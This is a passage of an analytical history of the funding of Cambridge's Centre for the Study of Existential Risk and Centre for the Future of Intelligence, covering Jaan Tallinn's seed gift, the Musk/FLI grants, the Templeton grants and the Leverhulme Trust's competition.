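The bid failed at a very late stage. In a later reply under his own update, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because the applicants wanted a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. He didn't say how much. He wrote that the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British public funder for those subjects, also turned down an application made that autumn, though its reviewers had ranked it highly.

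This is an applicant's account, and the reviewers' reports are not public. Most competitions turn down good proposals, so the failures could have been due as much to limited budgets as to the subject. Getting through two rounds at the European Research Council suggests that academic reviewers were willing to take existential risk seriously. In the final round, they may have been less willing to rank it above proposals in established fields, which could point to decades of results. Ó hÉigeartaigh later told an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that traditional funders do not easily support such far-reaching, interdisciplinary projects. He was thanking a donor, but he had said much the same straight after the rejection.

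The seed gift probably had little to do with the European proposal, since the founders and FHI submitted it months before CSER had a manager. Its value was clearer after the two public funders turned the project down. Price and Rees had full careers elsewhere, and without a paid manager the project might easily have faded. Ó hÉigeartaigh still had time to write applications and could reuse material from the failed ones. He thought several foundations might be interested and planned to approach them early in 2014.

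CSER was still very small. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2013) that September, a colleague described it as in development, with a board of directors and one employee. In 2014 Price, Rees and Tallinn gave the centre's first public lecture on existential risk, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. By then 26 scientists had signed up in support, including Stephen Hawking and the zoologist Robert May, but the centre still had no research team.

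In 2015, CSER secured grants, including one from the Templeton World Charity Foundation that paid for five postdoctoral researchers. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, four years after the taxi ride and almost three years after the headlines. With the European money, they could have started about a year and a half earlier.

### A little money first, more later

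Tallinn's gift to CSER followed his usual practice of starting newcomers with a little seed money and giving more if they did well. In 2018 he described this as cultivating diversity among smart people who shared his aims and wanted to reduce existential risk. Popular Science reported that he was spreading his money among 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping one approach would work.

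The sums Popular Science gives are totals to 2018, except for first payments.

| Recipient | First known payment | Total by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI | $5,000 | more than $600,000 |
| FHI | not given | more than $310,000 |
| CSER | close to $200,000 | not given |

Tallinn wrote to Yudkowsky after reading his essays, met him for four hours in a Californian café, and then gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. Over the next nine years or so, he increased this more than a hundredfold.

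CSER's first payment was about 40 times as large as the $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute, which already had an office and staff and could use the money straight away. A new centre at Cambridge needed a manager before it could do anything, and Tallinn, as one of its founders, had less reason to start with a token sum.

Giving in stages limits what a donor loses on a bad choice, and he learns more from watching people work for two years than from reading their application. It suits a subject in which few outside experts could say in advance whose work was promising. It is harder to apply to a university centre. In its first two years CSER had no research to judge, so Tallinn had to assess its progress from its lectures, its advisers and two applications to public funders that narrowly failed. CSER also needed grants with fixed terms, because it could not offer anyone a three-year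 contract on the strength of a donor's habit of giving more to people who did well.

### What a founder who pays can expect

There is no public sign that Tallinn attached written conditions to the gift. He may have had an agreement with the university, but the uses Ó hÉigeartaigh listed were broad enough to cover almost anything a new centre would do.

Even so, a founder has more ways to influence a centre than an ordinary donor, who can do little except decide whether to give again. Tallinn, who also invested in AI companies, helped to found the centre and decide its purpose. He was one of the three people guiding its first manager, and he was introducing the centre to people he knew. He could also give his opinion when the founders discussed which subjects to cover or which funder to approach. He would hardly have needed a contract clause to ensure that CSER studied AI, because Price, the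 Cambridge professor who had done most to set it up, had come to the subject through him.

Tallinn had much less control over the academic work. The four lead investigators on the European bid were all professors, and he was not among them. If the bid had succeeded, they would have answered to the European Research Council for the money. Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw an advantage in keeping the founder's share small, writing that a centre with money from respected academic funders probably looks more reputable than one funded mainly by its own organisers.

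Tallinn had hopes for the centre that some of its members did not share. In 2018 he told Popular Science that CSER's subjects other than AI, such as climate change and bioweapons, were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came to CSER worried about a widely accepted danger would stay because of the prospect of superintelligent machines. When a fellow guest at a Cambridge dinner tried to talk about the news, Tallinn said he wasn't interested in near-term risks. Rees, by contrast, was most concerned about biological risks, and had publicly offered bets that a biological disaster would kill about a million people in the coming years.

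A written condition favouring AI would have forced this disagreement into the open in 2012. The project might then have lost Rees, and with him much of the standing that Tallinn wanted Cambridge to give the subject. Perhaps that is one reason not to write such a condition down. If Tallinn thought that covering a broad range of subjects would eventually lead people to AI, he could tolerate colleagues who valued the other subjects for their own sake, at least for a while.

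The arrangement left Tallinn with little recourse if his hope failed. If researchers who came for climate change went on studying it, he could only argue with them or stop giving. The arrangement also makes his influence hard for others to trace. A foundation usually puts its conditions in a signed agreement, but there is no such record of a founder's remarks over dinner or a grateful manager's decision to keep a subject.

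## Project grants from Elon Musk and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 CSER received two large grants whose terms were much more specific than those of Tallinn's seed money. One came from Elon Musk through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and CSER shared it with FHI in Oxford. The other came directly from TWCF.

### Musk's gift and an open call

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then gave FLI $10 million for such research. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that he did so because he agreed with leading AI researchers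 that safety was important. Musk was also an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which welcomed the gift in *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute re-granted the money. The institute, then run by volunteers, planned to give away about $6 million in a first round and the other $4 million later. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), researchers at universities and other non-profits could apply for a project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 or a centre grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million. Either could last up to three years from September 2015. Overheads were limited to 15%, and academics could use the money to buy out their teaching.

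FLI considered only work on making AI more robust or beneficial, and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its 2015 abilities. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, a major American public funder of research, and vice versa. This probably didn't bother CSER's founders, who had already narrowly failed to win funding from two public funders.

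The selection took four months, whereas the European Research Council had taken most of a year to turn down the Cambridge and Oxford bid of 2013. Applicants sent a summary of a few hundred words and a short draft budget by 1 March, and a panel invited the best to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, a second panel ranked them, and FLI announced the results on 1 July.

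Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. The Future of Life Institute said it planned to award about $7 million, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists the total as $6.5 million. Some awards were small. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported that her project, which studies when human-level AI might arrive, had won $49,310 for a year. With a smaller grant from FHI, that was enough to fund one part-time researcher.

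### The second funder

The total exceeded $6 million because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Its staff had read the first-round applications and concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising ones. Open Philanthropy also hoped to keep good researchers from losing interest in the subject, since this was the first competition to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety.

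Musk required FLI to spend his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so any short project, however good, would leave money unspent. For example, if the panel funded a one-year project costing $200,000, it would have $1.8 million left that year for three-year projects. Those would use only $1.8 million in each of the next two years, leaving $400,000 unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution let the panel accept short projects, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over three years.

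Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money and had a good deal of influence over who got it. Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised it and later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy later reported that he had argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, probably only because of him, and four won grants. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy had much of this influence before it finalised its grant, because the prospect of more money was enough to bring it into the process.

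Open Philanthropy relied partly on what FLI chose to tell it about the applications. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money, which gave it a reason to make the applications look good, but it also wanted Open Philanthropy's advice, which was useful only if FLI was frank about their faults. FLI's estimate of the number of high-quality proposals led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong ones than its staff found. Open Philanthropy called this a minor problem and was pleased with the winners overall. FLI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, so Open Philanthropy's private criticisms may have been sharper.

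The small grants also had drawbacks. FLI advertised awards of $100,000 and up, but then advised finalists that a proposal under $100,000 was more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, though nobody established why. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. Open Philanthropy also came to worry that some researchers might describe work they were doing anyway as safety research. A small grant from a funder with a narrow purpose probably encourages this, since redescribing existing work takes less money than starting new work.

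FLI also split most of its multi-year awards into a series of one-year grants. It advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an American charity that holds donors' money and makes grants on their advice, and the charity paid the universities. Researchers reported to FLI, while their universities' administrators dealt with the fund. Some grantees said that the yearly instalments made it harder to plan work and get new posts approved, so Musk's money could be less useful to a university than an ordinary three-year grant.

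### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The programme's largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint research centre of Oxford and Cambridge. Nick Bostrom directed the centre and led it jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The award was the most FLI had offered for a centre and about a fifth of the programme's funding, roughly the share FLI had expected to spend on policy.

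The centre was meant to work out policies for advanced AI before anyone built it. The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a 190-word summary of the proposal, argues that governments have usually made policy for powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after the technologies existed. It adds that safety strategies for superintelligent machines might take decades to put into practice, so work on them had to begin early. The applicants offered to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies. The summary doesn't include a budget or show how the two universities would divide the money.

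The applicants knew the people running the competition well. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Bostrom were among CSER's first advisers. Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired in 2012, was heavily involved in helping FLI administer the competition. The published call has no rule on conflicts of interest, though the reviewers may have worked under one. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel had judged on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy was not wholly detached, since it later hired Dewey. But few people in 2015 knew enough about long-term AI policy to judge proposals on it, and most of them probably knew one another.

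The University of Oxford expected the £1 million award to make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) lists the work that followed. Bostrom wrote a paper on whether AI developers should publish their work openly, and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, drafted one on lessons from the atomic bomb. Stuart Armstrong worked on a paper about how people could safely interrupt a machine. The centre also held workshops on controlling AI and on responsible development.

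Almost everyone on the list worked at Oxford or with its researchers. The only item credited to Cambridge is setting up CFI, which had its own, much larger grant. Oxford seems to have done most of the research, though the list may only reflect who compiled it. Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER and helping to start CFI in those months.

By 2018 the centre's main work had become the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist. The programme studied China's AI strategy, relations between companies and governments, and the dynamics of a technology race. Jade Leung, one of its researchers, said at about this time that it did not yet have robust, concrete policies to recommend for the near term because too much basic analysis remained. The work therefore fell well short of the policy testing the applicants had offered to do. But the award helped start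 a research group that outlasted it, which is probably better than a premature list of recommendations.

Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic. A year and a half into the projects, it thought it would probably not have wanted to fund any of the competition's six policy and strategy projects directly, and that some might have gone ahead without this money. It said it had looked at them only briefly and had low confidence in this view. It didn't name the six, but the joint centre was presumably among them.

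### Two Templeton grants

TWCF gave its money directly and in larger amounts. It made two grants to Cambridge for research at CSER, and published the dates, sums and a short description of each in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* and *A Science of Global Risk*.

| | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | A Science of Global Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grant number | 0128 | 0367 |
| Dates | October 2015 to September 2018 | December 2019 to November 2022 |
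| Director | Huw Price | Martin Rees |
| Sum | $2,744,668 | $1,606,435 |
| Average per year | about $915,000 | about $535,000 |

The first grant was worth about £1.8 million at 2015 exchange rates. It paid for five postdoctoral researchers, who would have cost about £1 million at £200,000 each over three years. The rest presumably went on workshops, travel, senior academics' time and overheads. Neither the funder nor the recipient seems to have published the budget, application or grant agreement.

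In its description of the first project, Cambridge promised to start from "a preliminary model" of what studying and managing extreme technological risks requires, and to refine it by putting parts of it into practice and learning from the results. Cambridge said the project would produce scientific papers and best practices for reducing risks, and would greatly expand the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem. It hoped this work would substantially reduce the chance of technology wiping out the human species.

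It would have been hard to fail on those terms. In the description, the researchers don't commit to a number of papers or a particular question, and nobody could measure three years later whether the probability of extinction had fallen. The agreement itself probably listed specific outputs, because TWCF's current rules require a grantee to ask permission before dropping one. But the loose wording also suited a subject with few settled methods. If Price had promised ten papers on engineered viruses, his team would have had to write them even if the first year had shown that something else mattered more.

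Four years later, Cambridge made more definite promises for the second project. Its three strands were tools for forecasting global risks and modelling how they interact, practical policy proposals, and a wider community of people who would use the research. Cambridge promised a series of academic papers, policy reports, two books and media work for the public. TWCF describes the first project as a pilot, although it cost 70% more than the second.

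The dangers changed as well. In the first description, AI might take the power to do catastrophic harm "out of our hands altogether", the possibility that had brought Tallinn and Price together. In the second, the AI example is malicious use, in which the machine does what its owner wants and its owner intends the harm. This example appears beside pandemics and biodiversity loss, under a definition of global risk as one that regions or industries cannot contain, which includes many disasters that civilisation would survive. The new emphasis suited Rees, who directed the second grant. Price had meanwhile become director of CFI.

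### The fourteen months between them

The first grant ended in September 2018 and the second began in December 2019. If CSER had kept spending at the first grant's rate, it would have needed almost $1.1 million from elsewhere to cover the gap. Researchers whose contracts ended with the first grant could hardly have waited more than a year for the second.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) evidently kept working. Its *Six Month Report* (2019), which covers November 2018 to April 2019, has sections on recruitment, expert workshops, public lectures and publications. Its next report, in September 2019, still listed "Managing Extreme Technological Risks" as one of the centre's four research areas, almost a year after the grant of that name had run out.

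The money most likely came from a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, and matching money from philanthropists and foundations. *Fundraising Success*, an undated notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described these, together with other new grants and renewals, as covering 2019 to 2024. The notice gives no sums or starting month, so it doesn't show how CSER paid for the last three months of 2018. CSER may have used unrestricted gifts or other project grants that were still running.

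The matching money may also have helped CSER get the renewal. If TWCF already had something like its present rule on outside money for large renewals, CSER could have pointed to its five-year grant from a Cambridge charity. This might also explain why the second grant was so much smaller, although CSER may simply have asked for less.

### Why "Other Charitable Purposes"

TWCF filed both CSER grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which is not one of the six main areas in which Sir John Templeton wanted his foundation to work. TWCF's *Core Funding Areas* lists these six areas. The largest, "Big Questions in Science and in Religion", receives more than 60% of the foundation's resources. The others are individual freedom and free markets, exceptional cognitive genius, the development of character, genetics, and voluntary family planning.

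Big Questions has three parts. One covers human nature, including consciousness, free will, forgiveness and prayer. Another covers the natural world, from quantum physics to evolution, and requires applicants to explain the theological or philosophical impact of their project. The last covers the divine, including the nature of God and the power of prayer. TWCF says that it advocates no religious theme over any other, but it wants the results to enhance "humanistic and religious understandings" of the world.

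CSER's work would have fitted there only with some effort. An applicant could argue that human extinction is a very big question, or that thinking about it encourages future-mindedness, a virtue Sir John particularly valued. The foundation used the residual heading instead, so it apparently accepted the project as worthwhile in itself. It used the same heading for a later grant to Oxford, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *AI and Human Flourishing*, which suggests that it sometimes puts projects on the social effects of technology under that heading. The filing doesn't prove that the agreement had no other conditions, but it makes a demand for theological impact unlikely.

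### The quarrel over Templeton money

Many scientists distrusted the Templeton name long before CSER accepted Templeton money. In April 2011 Martin Rees won the £1 million Templeton Prize, which comes from the John Templeton Foundation, TWCF's sister body. Sir John Templeton had founded the prize in 1972 to reward progress in religion, and its first winner was Mother Teresa. From the 1980s it went increasingly to scientists. Connor (2011) collected critical reactions to Rees's award in *For the love of God... scientists in uproar at £1m religion prize*.

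The biologist Richard Dawkins said that the prize would look great on Templeton's CV but not so good on Rees's. Harry Kroto, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought the foundation simply gave the prize to the most senior scientist it could find who would say something nice about religion. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, considered the foundation "sneakier than the creationists" because it brought faith into a discipline that depends on doubt. The philosopher Anthony Grayling objected to making religion respectable by mixing it with science, which he compared to mixing astrology with astronomy.

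Rees replied that he saw no reason for concern, because the foundation supported a variety of worthwhile research at Cambridge and many other places. He has no religious beliefs, and he took the award as a sign that the foundation's sympathies were not too narrow. Banks (2011), in *Martin Rees wins £1m Templeton Prize*, adds that Rees called his own views on science and religion "rather boring", tried to avoid discussing them, and did not intend to start writing about them.

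This is a fair answer to Kroto, since Rees had said little about religion, good or bad. It also partly answers the fear that the funder dictates results. It doesn't answer Dawkins's complaint, which was about reputation. If the foundation wants people to see religion and science as partners, a prize for an unbelieving Astronomer Royal serves that aim better than a prize for a bishop, even if Rees says nothing in support. One of his nominators, Robert Williams, praised the foundation for carrying on these discussions "in less directly religious language and context". He meant this as a compliment, but Coyne had accused the foundation of much the same thing.

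The complaint about reputation, at least, also applies to CSER's grant, because the two foundations have similar aims. TWCF publicised its connection with CSER through a video about the centre's work on extreme risks and later a podcast with Rees and two CSER colleagues. Anyone who thinks that Templeton grants make religion more respectable could reasonably cite these as examples. Rees's prize may also have made it easier for CSER to approach TWCF, since he was already known in Templeton circles, but there is no sign that it led directly to the grant.

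### Looking for a religious slant

The worry about results is easier to check, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published lists of what the two projects produced. *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* lists nearly thirty papers, videos and reports for the first grant. They deal with supervolcanoes, chemical weapons, the collapse of ecosystems, ways of combining expert judgements, and how Parliament might represent future generations. CSER's page for the second grant lists about twenty titles, including work on food shortages, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. None of the titles on either list is about religion, faith or spirituality.

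Titles are a crude test of a funder's influence, because a funder can also make some subjects awkward to raise. Population is the most obvious such subject here, since TWCF supports only voluntary family planning and opposes coercive population policies. Yet its page for the second grant links to a paper that opens by connecting many of the most pressing problems of the age to changes in human population, so researchers were evidently free at least to raise the subject.

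The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) has funded other projects that deal openly with religion or spirituality. In 2017 it gave $195,421 to Jesus College, Cambridge, for a project led by the writer John Cornwell. TWCF's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* describes the project as a response to the way machine learning challenges human self-understanding, as expressed in the humanities and religious traditions. The foundation filed the grant under Big Questions. It has also funded a study of virtual reality as a tool for spiritual progress and one on argumentation in science and religious education. Because TWCF can find applicants who openly include religion in their projects, it did not need to introduce the subject covertly through a centre for studying catastrophes.

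The project pages of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) acknowledge the grants, and the first page adds a standard disclaimer that the authors' opinions do not necessarily reflect the foundation's. CSER printed a similar line in the report of its 2018 conference on catastrophic risk, which the first grant helped to pay for. Such disclaimers protect the foundation at least as much as the researchers, so they are weak evidence of independence. The lists of outputs are better evidence, and they look like the work of a secular research centre with wide interests.

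None of the titles listed for the first grant is about the danger from AI, even though Cambridge had named AI and biotechnology as its leading examples when it described the project. The lists are rough guides, since they include papers by outside scholars and may omit some of the centre's own. CSER's researchers could also use other grants, including Musk's, for their AI work. But TWCF's money seems to have mostly supported research on other risks and on general methods for judging them.

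### Templeton money at CFI

TWCF also funded work on AI at CFI. In December 2018, two months after CSER's first grant ended, TWCF began a grant of $229,960 for a project that ran until July 2021. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* names Kanta Dihal as the project's director. The Cambridge Faculty of English confirms that the project was based at CFI, and lists Sarah Dillon, Stephen Cave and Beth Singler as her colleagues.

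The researchers argued that academics and policymakers in the United States and Europe dominated the discussion of AI, even though public perceptions would affect how every part of the world developed, used and regulated it. They wanted to understand more fully how different cultures imagine the technology. TWCF filed this grant under Big Questions, and the project's public description contains no religious claim.

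The money could not have helped with CSER's gap, because it belonged to a different project at a different centre. It also came to only about $86,000 a year, enough to pay for roughly one researcher, while the Leverhulme Trust was giving CFI an average of £1 million a year.

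## The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million competition and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2014 to 2021

CFI's £1 million a year came from a Leverhulme Trust competition open to almost any subject outside medicine. The Trust announced on 10 December 2014 that it would fund new research centres at British universities, with up to £10 million each over ten years.

According to the Leverhulme Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the competition aimed to encourage bold, "disruptive" thinking that could produce a step-change in a field and transform understanding of a topic that matters to contemporary societies. The Trust expected each centre to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations, and to become internationally recognised. It also noted its reputation for supporting research that was "perhaps somewhat higher risk".

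This suited people who wanted to study the long-term future of AI, because Leverhulme was now looking for subjects that were not yet traditional disciplines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, had partly blamed the failure of the 2013 European bid on existential risk not being a traditional academic discipline.

The Trust's board hoped to repeat the competition if enough researchers wanted it, and evidently enough did. The Trust's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements 2020* (2020) lists it among the schemes that run every three years.

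### One bid per university

Each British university could lead only one bid. This limited the number of applications the Trust received, but universities had to make the first selection themselves, often between colleagues in unrelated fields.

In the blog post *Picking Winners* (Fundermental, 2015), a university research officer describes handling the competition at one institution. The officer advertised it and gave academics a month and a half to submit three pages each. Meanwhile, the officer spoke to at least three groups that planned to apply, helped another look for partners and answered many emails.

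The Trust had given universities little guidance. It wanted a centre unlike any other in the world, but also a realistic plan. One academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, so the officer rang the Trust. Its staff were surprised by the question and explained that it meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. Other academics asked whether they needed international partners, and whether the Trust would prefer a hub and spoke model, in which one university leads and others host partner groups.

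Ten groups applied. A panel drawn from several faculties compared very different proposals and guessed how the Trust would judge each one. Within about three months of the Trust's announcement, the officer had written to tell one group that it had been chosen and the other nine that they had not. The officer resented doing the Trust's work for it, but was also grateful, because the competition had started ten collaborations that might produce something useful even without the money.

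The Trust never saw nine of those ten ideas. This arrangement probably disadvantages new subjects. Although the Trust had said publicly that it welcomed risk, a university with one chance at £10 million has good reason to choose a group that already looks likely to win. If 50 universities had each submitted a bid, four awards would have meant a success rate of 8%, half the Trust's usual rate of about one in six. A group that first had to beat nine others at its own university would have had less than one chance in a hundred.

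No comparable account of Cambridge's own selection seems to exist. Huw Price led the AI proposal. His reputation and that of Martin Rees, his co-founder at CSER, would probably have impressed a panel of Cambridge colleagues at least as much as they would the Trust's reviewers.

Universities now start choosing their bids much earlier. The next round opens in February 2027, and the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* describes an internal contest that began in August 2026. Academics must submit an expression of interest and then a full internal application, and a panel picks the university's one bid before the Trust opens the scheme.

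The limit applied only to the lead university. Under the 2018 round's rules, a university could join any number of other bids as a partner, and the first round presumably worked similarly. This let researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) take part in Cambridge's bid without first winning a contest at Oxford, and Oxford could still lead a bid on another subject.

### The four winners

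The Trust announced the results in early December 2015. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) described the four new centres in its next newsletter.

| Centre | University and director | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, Huw Price | Develop a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI |
| Forensic Science | Dundee, Sue Black | Overcome inertia in forensic science and open it to innovation |
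| Functional Materials Design | Liverpool, Andrew Cooper | Design materials at the atomic scale with the help of computer science |
| Climate Change Mitigation | Sheffield, David Beerling | Address global climate change |

CFI was the only one about AI. The Liverpool chemists planned to use advanced computing, but as a tool for making materials.

If each centre received the full £10 million, the four accounted for more than a third of the £110 million the Trust awarded in 2015. The Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the centres a vote of confidence in British researchers at a time when funding for scholarly inquiry was under great pressure.

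CFI also differed from the other three in having a philosopher as its director and the support of a humanities centre. When the Trust invited bids for the 2018 round, it said that many first-round proposals had been multidisciplinary but "framed primarily in physical and life science terms", and that it hoped the next set would make fuller use of the social sciences and humanities. The Cambridge proposal may have stood out from the many laboratory proposals because of its ties to the humanities, though the Trust has not said so.

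### A proposal from CSER

Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, developed the proposal with help from CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that housed CSER. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, credits both centres with "pivotal roles". Price told the University of Cambridge (2015) that nobody could have put together such an ambitious proposal, across four universities and many disciplines, without CRASSH's vision and expertise.

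CSER could not yet offer much research of its own, because its first postdoctoral researchers had started only about three months before the Trust announced the winners. The proposal therefore relied on senior academics who already had posts. Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering and a machine learning specialist, would be Price's deputy. Nick Bostrom of FHI at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley would lead the partner groups. Russell had said that the arrival of machines more intelligent than people would be "the biggest event in human history".

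Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a separate centre on AI alone instead of asking for money to expand CSER. They don't seem to have explained this choice in public, but the competition's terms suggest some reasons. The Trust does not fund medical research, and in 2018 it expressly ruled out studies of disease in humans and animals, so engineered pandemics, one of CSER's main subjects, would have been an awkward fit. The Trust also wanted something without an equivalent elsewhere, and CSER already existed. By 2018 every centre also had to call itself the "Leverhulme Centre for" something, so CSER would have had to change a name that it had spent three years making known.

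### The return on Tallinn's gift

Three years after Jaan Tallinn's seed gift of £125,000, the centre he had co-founded helped to win £10 million, about 80 times as much. That ratio is a crude measure of the gift's return, but it has some basis. The gift had set up the centre that the winning application came from, and part of the money was for staff time spent on writing grant applications.

But it isn't clear that Tallinn's money paid for this application. His gift had bought out part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time for an initial six to twelve months, and the Trust announced its competition about a year and a half after that period began. By then, Ó hÉigeartaigh's salary may have come from a further gift or from another source.

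Price and Rees had also shown with their European bid that they could write a strong proposal without a paid manager. If Tallinn had given nothing, Price might still have led a bid on AI through CRASSH. It would probably have been harder without a manager to coordinate a proposal from four universities while he did his own job. This does not support the much larger claim that £125,000 produced £10 million.

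Other donors can also claim some credit for the grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge University*, wrote that CFI built on the work of FHI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and on Elon Musk's grants programme, which he said had massively boosted the field. He also wrote that the centre took its agenda from FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. By this reasoning, James Martin deserves some of the credit because his endowment kept FHI going in its early years, and Tallinn deserves further credit as a co-founder of FLI. If every donor claimed the full £10 million, the same money would be counted several times.

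Singling out CSER because it succeeded can also overstate the return on Tallinn's seed money. He was backing several other organisations, and most of them won nothing on this scale from a traditional British charity. A fair estimate would include all of them, along with CSER's two narrow failures.

Without CFI, the Trust would probably have spent the £10 million on another centre, so the gain to British research as a whole was close to zero. The study of AI's future did gain, which was what Tallinn wanted, although he would not have chosen everything that CFI went on to study.

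The evidence suggests that Tallinn's money helped to keep a small group together, with a host and somebody to write applications, until a suitable competition came along. Nobody could have counted on such a competition in 2012, two years before the Trust announced one. The value of this sort of seed funding depends almost entirely on whether an opportunity appears.

### The conditions

Oxford Law Faculty's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* contains the Trust's detailed terms for the round after CFI's. CFI probably accepted similar terms, but there is direct evidence for only some of them. The Trust's newsletter summary of the first call gave the sum, the length and the limit on bids, but not the cost rules.

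| Condition | 2018 round | Evidence for the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and length | Up to £1 million a year for five to ten years | Up to £10 million over ten years |
| Lead bids | One per university | The same |
| Research staff | At least 75% of the budget | Applicants were already distinguishing staff costs from associated costs, but no percentage is known |
| Associated costs | At most 25% of the budget | As above |
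| Overheads and infrastructure | None | No direct statement, but the Trust's other grants do not pay overheads either |
| Review | Halfway through the grant | All the Trust's centres have a five-year review |
| Name | "Leverhulme Centre for..." | All four winners have names of this form |
| Follow-on grant | Normally none | No direct statement |

In 2014 the Trust offered ten years of funding, and by 2018 applicants could ask for as few as five. The Trust also seems to have relaxed its demand for novelty. Fundermental had understood the 2014 competition to require that no equivalent centre exist anywhere in the world. In 2018 the Trust asked only that a centre not duplicate existing activity on a comparable scale, whether at a university or in a centre funded by the research councils. CFI would have met the later requirement more easily, because although FHI and CSER were already studying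 the long-term risks of AI in 2015, neither had anything like £1 million a year for it.

Under the 2018 rules, "research staff" covered research assistants, postgraduate students and the cost of replacing an academic's teaching. "Associated costs" covered technical and computing support, travel and consumables. A university therefore had to spend most of the money on employing and training people, and could not use it for building a laboratory or for central administration. The rule suited CFI's subject, which needs many researchers and little equipment, but would have restricted the Liverpool chemists more.

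The Trust also refused to pay on the basis of full economic costing, so the host had to provide offices and any other support with only a partial government subsidy.

Because the Trust would normally give no follow-on grant, it encouraged centres to find other funders while its own money lasted. Whether a centre continued afterwards was up to the people running it and their university. The Templeton World Charity Foundation did give CSER a second grant, but the Trust had a good reason for its policy. If it added three centres every three years and renewed them all indefinitely, after thirty years it would be supporting thirty centres at a cost of up to £30 million a year, nearly a third of the £100 million a year it planned to spend between 2020 and 2024. Without renewals, it would never have more than about ten or twelve centres at a time, and new subjects could compete in every round.

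### What £1 million a year buys

Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts. If each researcher cost £60,000 a year in salary, pension and employer's taxes, ten would cost £600,000 a year. If CFI followed the 2018 rules, it had to spend at least £750,000 of each year's £1 million on research staff.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ten postdoctoral researchers | £600,000 |
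| Research students, assistants and replacement teaching | £150,000 |
| Travel, workshops, technical and computing support | £250,000 |
| **Total from the Trust** | **£1,000,000** |

So ten posts fit comfortably, with £150,000 a year left over for other research staff. The centre could also have spent more than 75% on staff, since the rule set a minimum. But salaries tend to rise, and if they rose by 3% a year, the same ten posts would cost about £783,000 in the tenth year and about £6.9 million over the decade. That is below the £7.5 million minimum for staff, but it leaves much less for students and replacement teaching. A careful director would either hold back some money in the early years or let a post or two lapse near the end.

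The budget leaves out the overheads, which the universities had to pay. If every £200,000 of direct costs brings £150,000 of overheads, then £1 million a year brings £750,000, or £7.5 million over ten years. The four universities would have shared this cost, and the three British ones could offset some of it with government subsidy. Even so, a university that wins £10 million also agrees to spend several million pounds of its own.

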